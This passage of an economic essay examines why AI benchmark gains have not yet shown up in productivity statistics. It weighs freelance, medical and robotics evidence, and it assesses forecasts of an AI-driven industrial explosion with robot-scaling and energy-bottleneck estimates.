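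SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, covering 2.26 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. The study found that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, and that clients paid more attention to price and less to qualifications. But OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours.

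Clients can hire fewer freelancers even if AI agents can't finish whole projects, because they can use AI for part of a job or accept a rougher result. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes a survey of 1,106 employed adults in which one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. This shows that AI is replacing some paid work, but not that the economy is producing more. Total output depends partly on whether the people who lose that work find other work.

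### The national figures

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and about 2% a year from the end of 2019 to 2025. Some of the faster growth may come from AI, but the speed-up began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and remote working and new businesses may also have helped. Short-term figures are too erratic to show how much AI contributed. The bureau estimated at the time that productivity fell in the first quarter of 2025, then grew at annual rates above 4% in each of the next two quarters.

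A small gain from AI would be hard to see in these figures. If the 1.4% of hours that Bick and colleagues measured as saved had all gone into extra output over two years, they would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is more than the whole improvement since 2019, but much less than the usual change from one quarter to the next.

Epoch AI estimates that GDP statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that Nvidia earns in the US from chips made abroad. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Correcting it would raise measured productivity, but the extra output would come from designing chips, so the correction would not show whether an accountant gets more done with AI. Similarly, spending on AI computing infrastructure, which doubled to 1.4% of GDP by early 2026, adds to GDP as soon as firms build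 data centres, whether or not anyone uses them well.

### Diagnosis without a patient

In a Microsoft study published in Science in October 2026, the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

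This is strong evidence that AI can reason about illness, including choosing what to find out next. But in a simulation, the AI only has to ask for an examination to get the result. In a hospital, someone has to listen to the heart, draw the blood and persuade a frightened child to lie still in the scanner. The AI would also depend on how well they did it.

The effect on productivity depends on how much time a doctor saves, which the accuracy scores don't measure. Suppose a doctor spends 5 minutes of a 20-minute appointment working out the diagnosis and the other 15 examining, explaining and treating. An AI that took over all the diagnosis would let the doctor see a third more patients (20/15). It would save the same five minutes whether it was 83% or 100% accurate, provided the doctor trusted it enough not to check.

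Even so, the study weakens the claim that physical work will hold medicine back as much as it does now. Physicians are scarce partly because diagnosis takes years to learn. If an AI chose the examinations and interpreted the results, nurses could carry out many of them, so the same physical work would need fewer doctors. Whether that would be safe depends on whether nurses' findings would be as reliable as doctors', which a simulation that supplies the results can't test.

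More accurate diagnosis might hardly appear in productivity statistics. Statisticians measure much of health care output by counting appointments and procedures. A patient who gets the right diagnosis at the first visit needs fewer of both, so measured output could even fall while patients' health improved.

### Which explanation fits best?

The physical interface limits how much of the economy these tests apply to, and it will matter more as AI takes over computer work. But it can't explain why developers' gains are so much smaller than you would expect from the test scores, because developers work entirely on computers. If the physical interface were the main obstacle, only hospitals, shops and builders would lag behind, and software firms would already be turning almost all of their faster coding into extra output, but Chen and Stratton's firms are not doing so.

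Unreliable AI explains more of what researchers have observed, including the time experts spend on reviews, the extra revisions in software firms and the low scores on whole projects. If unreliability is the cause, a better model should bring gains immediately, as it did in METR's comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. It would be most useful to measure how many minutes people spend checking each piece of AI work, and whether that number falls as models improve. If people keep checking just as carefully when errors are rare, the ceiling of about 3.6 times for GDPval tasks will hold even for excellent models.

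Slow reorganisation is harder to separate from unreliability, because both can produce a queue of code waiting for review. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to change the economy because firms had to change how they worked. A firm could shorten its queue by training more reviewers or writing better automatic tests. But the larger share of updates that need revising suggests that the code is part of the problem. If organisation were the only obstacle, reviews would start later but find no more to fix than before. A clearer test would compare firms that use the same model but organise reviews differently.

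Windfall Trust describes a theory by the economist Phil Trammell under which this delay looks worse than it is. Trammell, who co-wrote the growth survey, argues that AI saves little until it can do most of the tasks in a sequence, because a person who steps in between tasks still has to follow the whole job. Gains would then start late but grow quickly. The theory would gain support if firms saw small savings for years and then large ones soon after AI took over the last few steps.

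National statistics probably miss some of AI's benefits, such as better diagnoses, but workers' own reports can exaggerate them, as the developers' reports did in 2025. Chen and Stratton avoided both problems by counting code updates and finished work, and still found that only part of the gain reached output. If national statistics were missing a boom, direct counts of finished software, processed insurance claims or correctly treated patients would already be rising much faster than GDP.

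The most hopeful explanation, and the easiest to test, is that productivity gains lag behind benchmark scores. The Danish and American surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and METR measured its slowdown among developers using AI in early 2025. Since then, scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen about sixfold, and METR's developers have probably gone from losing time with AI to saving it. Repeating the surveys with the same questions would show how much the gains have grown. If users still saved only about 5% of their time in 2026, better models and more practice would not be enough for productivity to catch up with benchmark scores.

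A single large experiment could separate several of these explanations. Companies could randomly assign teams to get the newest model, a redesigned way of working, both or neither, and then count finished work instead of asking people how fast they felt. The experiment would need to include teams that do a lot of physical work, such as hospital ward staff, as well as software and accounting teams. If the new model helped on its own, reliability was the main obstacle. If it helped only alongside the redesign, the main obstacle was a lack of reorganisation. If neither helped on the wards but both helped in the offices, the physical interface would be the most likely reason.

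## Could AI build its own physical means of action?

Despite evidence that robots lag behind software, people who expect fast growth argue that an AI system capable of all cognitive work would soon gain physical means of action. It would start by directing human workers, then design and run robots, and eventually use robots to build more robots and the factories that make them. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is named for this last stage, in which physical capacity would feed its own growth.

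They expect an explosion in physical production to start later and move more slowly than one in AI's thinking abilities. A company can copy a trained model at once but would need years to build millions of robots. The evidence is also weaker for the later stages. Researchers have run trials in which people follow AI guidance, but nobody has seen a group of factories that can copy itself.

### AI-directed human labour

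Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI system watches and advises them. The system could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. They multiply three gains to estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the best would double output, running every firm like the top firms would triple it, and moving people from office jobs into manual work would double it again.

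The first two gains probably overlap, since the best-run firms tend to employ many of the best workers. The last one looks too high for the US, because if a third of workers do cognitive work, moving them all to manual work would raise the manual workforce by only half. Multiplying 1.5 for that gain by the low end of Davidson and Hadshar's evidence for the other two (1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms) gives a bit less than a fourfold rise. That would still be huge, if people can follow AI guidance that well.

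Heart scans give the most encouraging evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) gave half a day's training and a few practice patients to eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. Software then showed the nurses how to move the probe and recorded the picture when it was good enough. They scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists could judge the four main features, such as the size of the heart's main pumping chamber, in every scan. For the large vein that enters the heart from below, 78% of the nurses' scans were usable, compared with 98% of the experts'. The research team included staff from DESKi, which makes the software.

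The software greatly increased the number of people who could perform scans, though it didn't make anyone scan faster. The US has about 90,000 sonographers and more than 5 million nurses and primary care doctors.

A different program did less well in rural Australia. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) studied ten nurses, doctors and health workers who were new to heart scans. The participants got good enough pictures through one part of the chest in 72% of patients and through another in 55%, but got both views in only 45%. Wright and colleagues consider the method better suited to use when no sonographer is available than to routine use.

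The gain can be small for people who already know a job. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for Instacart, a US grocery delivery company. Shoppers who received AI directions to products were about 3% more productive. Less experienced shoppers relied on the directions more but didn't consistently do better.

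Longer and more complicated work is even harder to guide. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus chatbots during eight weeks of hands-on laboratory work. About 5% of the chatbot group and 7% of the internet-only group finished the main series of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did tend to get further through the individual steps.

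Guidance seems to work best when the software can detect the result of each movement and correct it immediately, as the ultrasound program does. Rewiring a house is more like the laboratory work, because it has many steps and mistakes may stay hidden until the end. Today's models are much better than the chatbots of mid-2025, and a camera on the electrician's helmet would give them more information than a typed question does. But none of these trials supports the claim that guidance would double output per worker, let alone raise physical output tenfold.

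### Is robot hardware already good enough?

In the AI Frontiers essay, Damon Binder says he thinks robots are limited mainly by a lack of intelligence. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build undersea structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Binder argues that if people can do skilled work with such crude tools, an AI system with the same skills could too.

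These examples are good evidence that skilled work doesn't require a perfect hand, but weaker evidence that robots can do it cheaply, because, as Binder notes, remote control was worth the money only where a person couldn't go. A person steering a robot supplies all the intelligence, so if the work is slow, the cause is the machine or the controls. One such cause, the lack of force feedback, would also hamper a more intelligent controller unless the robot had better sensors.

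*Physical AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, humanoid robot makers still need to cut costs, improve dexterity, keep robots running for longer and make them safe to use without fences. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* recalls a robot business that had good hardware but made little money, partly because people had to maintain the machines.

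Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. This leaves out upkeep and supervision. If those cost $8 an hour, as in the earlier example, a robot working at 90% of human speed would pay for itself in about nine weeks. At 30% of human speed, it would save only $1 an hour and would wear out long before it had paid for itself.

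Binder's claim therefore depends on how much software improvements can speed up robots. They can clearly help, since a new model made Generalist's robots fold boxes almost three times as fast, and motors don't improve at that rate. But folding boxes needs little sense of touch, so the result is weaker evidence about plumbing or wiring.

### How fast could machines copy themselves?

Once robots can do every job involved in making robots, including mining the ore and building the power plants, growth depends on how long the machines take to produce new machines of equal value.

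Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly manufacturing could double its own buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to a little under half of what their buildings and equipment were worth. If all of that added value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Running the factories day and night under AI management might cut this to a year or less.

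Their other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid that works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as productive. It does about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the robot costs $100,000 only if its maker can use existing factories. Building new ones quickly raises the doubling time to one or two years, and replacing engineers with cheap AI lowers it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, and describe the whole paper as a rough research note.

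Binder reaches a similar answer with better data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Binder replaces the cost of workers with the cost of robots and computing, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output doubles about once a year if the economy reinvests everything, and every 20 months if people consume half. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which gives the details, output still doubles in just over two years when robots and computing cost ten times as much.

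Binder measures physical output, such as steel and electricity, without converting it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. An industrial explosion is therefore not the same as explosive economic growth. If people spent most of their income on teachers and nurses, whose work robots hadn't taken over, steel production could double every year while measured GDP grew much more slowly.

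The calculation also assumes full automation. Binder acknowledges this, and says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum introducing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

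Binder argues that production could still grow a lot if a few tasks couldn't be automated. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who had lost their job could do the remaining task. This holds if the task is easy to learn, like loading trucks, but the shortage would come much sooner if the task were maintaining high-voltage equipment, at least until enough people had trained for it.

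Growth could also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots become cheap enough for their growth rate to double. Suppose it takes three doublings, starting at one a year. The first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would grow without limit within six years, so something else would run out first. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit flies multiply that fast. This is a guess about physical limits, and they warn that slower progress in factories or other equipment could hold robots back.

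### Factories, materials, energy and permits

Today's economy makes too little machinery to grow this fast from the start. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, by Binder, models the shift to making more while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy is the slowest of the essential industries to grow, because power plants are expensive and the economy already uses so much power. Taking over existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since people still need most of them and houses are poorly suited to use as factories.

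Delays matter a great deal because a factory that takes a year to build ties up steel and labour that could have gone into something productive sooner. The table gives Binder's estimates of how long energy output takes to double once machines can do everything, if factories run around the clock.

| Average delay before new capital is in use | Half of output invested | 30% of output invested |
|---|---|---|
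| None | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Half a year | 4.3 years | 5.3 years |
| One year | 5.8 years | 6.7 years |

Because builders add materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, which puts them in the lower half of the table. The second doubling of energy output is faster, taking another 2.3 years in the middle case. So even on Binder's assumptions, the first few years after full automation would look like an investment boom, with rising prices for machinery and construction workers, rather than an economy that doubles every year.

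Metals are a smaller problem. As the best deposits ran out, mining copper, nickel and zinc might take two or three times as much equipment, but mining is such a small part of the economy that this would lengthen the doubling time by little more than a week. Oil is scarcer, and quadrupling the economy would use up most of what remains. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power instead would take closer to two years to double.

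Readers of the series have challenged Binder most on chips. One commenter suspected that advanced chip factories would be the main bottleneck because they take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment to matter, but had not studied the question in detail and conceded that the problem may be hidden in the tables, within a larger industry. This is a serious gap in the analysis, since every robot and AI worker needs chips.

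Binder's model leaves out permits. Waiting for a permit costs a firm less than waiting for a building to go up, because the firm can apply early and needn't buy the steel until the permit arrives. But a government can also refuse a permit. Binder argues that the profits would be so large that some country or US state would always say yes, and the others would follow or fall behind. That place would still need chips, motors and machine tools from elsewhere, just as American robot makers now need Chinese motors.

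Safety approval would probably slow robots in homes and hospitals more than robots in factories, where a company can keep people out. That helps Binder's argument, because an industrial explosion needs mines, building sites and factories but could happen without household robots. Approval and expansion can be slow when machines mix with the public, as with driverless taxis. The speaker in Asterisk expects Waymo to need years to replace most taxi drivers, even though its software now works.

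### How many robots, and by when?

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that makers ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, about twice the first-half figure, and that none wear out. If shipments double every year, the number of robots in the world after n more years is

50,000 × (2^(n+1) − 1)

which reaches 50 million after about nine years. If shipments quadruple every year, it takes about five.

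| Growth in shipments | Shipments in 2030 | Stock reaches 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Double every three years | 126,000 | About 2049 |
| Double every year | 800,000 | About 2035 |
| Quadruple every year | 12.8 million | About 2031 |

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives an average doubling time of three years for robots of all kinds. Doubling every year would bring humanoids close to IDC's forecast of 750,000 in 2030. Quadrupling every year would bring them within the 5 to 15 million a year that Epoch AI considers plausible by 2030 if demand jumps, according to Binder's second post.

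The fastest path would soon run into a shortage of parts. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a joint accurately, can currently make enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If shipments quadrupled, they would exceed that number in 2028. To avoid the shortage, new gearbox factories would have to be under construction by 2027, before most buyers know whether humanoids are worth having.

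Robots should get cheaper as more are made. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that costs fall 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production would then cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000.

Fifty million robots working 6,000 hours a year at 90% of human speed would do the work of about 135 million full-time employees, or roughly 4% of the world's workers. That could transform manufacturing without replacing most manual work. This estimate assumes that every robot is doing productive work, which most of today's humanoids aren't.

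### Experiments take time

The economy Binder describes needs no new science, but it can't start until someone develops robots that can do every job, which takes research. AI helps most with the parts of research done on a computer. Coey expects incentives to direct AI researchers toward whatever holds the economy back, but even then they would have to test their answers. Faster research adds little in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for much the same reason.

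*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a Scientific American article on the study, reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

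The backlog could grow without science slowing down. Scientists might be running more experiments than before while AI gives them ideas even faster, and a longer list could let them choose better experiments. The survey may also overrepresent frequent AI users, because the researchers recruited participants through online panels. Still, the answers fit the critics' prediction that when thinking speeds up, laboratory work becomes the bottleneck.

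Suppose a new robot hand takes six months to design and eighteen to build and test. If AI made the design instant, the project would take eighteen months instead of twenty-four, so progress would be a third faster. To double the pace, AI would also have to cut building and testing to a year, perhaps by simulating some tests or learning more from each one.

Automated laboratories could shorten the queue too. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation so far mostly covers some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate. These laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

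More robots would allow more tests at once, which is the best reason to think the backlog could shrink quickly after a slow start. A company could run a thousand robot hands day and night and find in a week the faults that ten hands would reveal in two years, except those that appear only after a hand has had two years of wear. Engineers can age parts faster by running them hotter and under heavier loads, but they then have to check whether parts fail the same way in a customer's warehouse.
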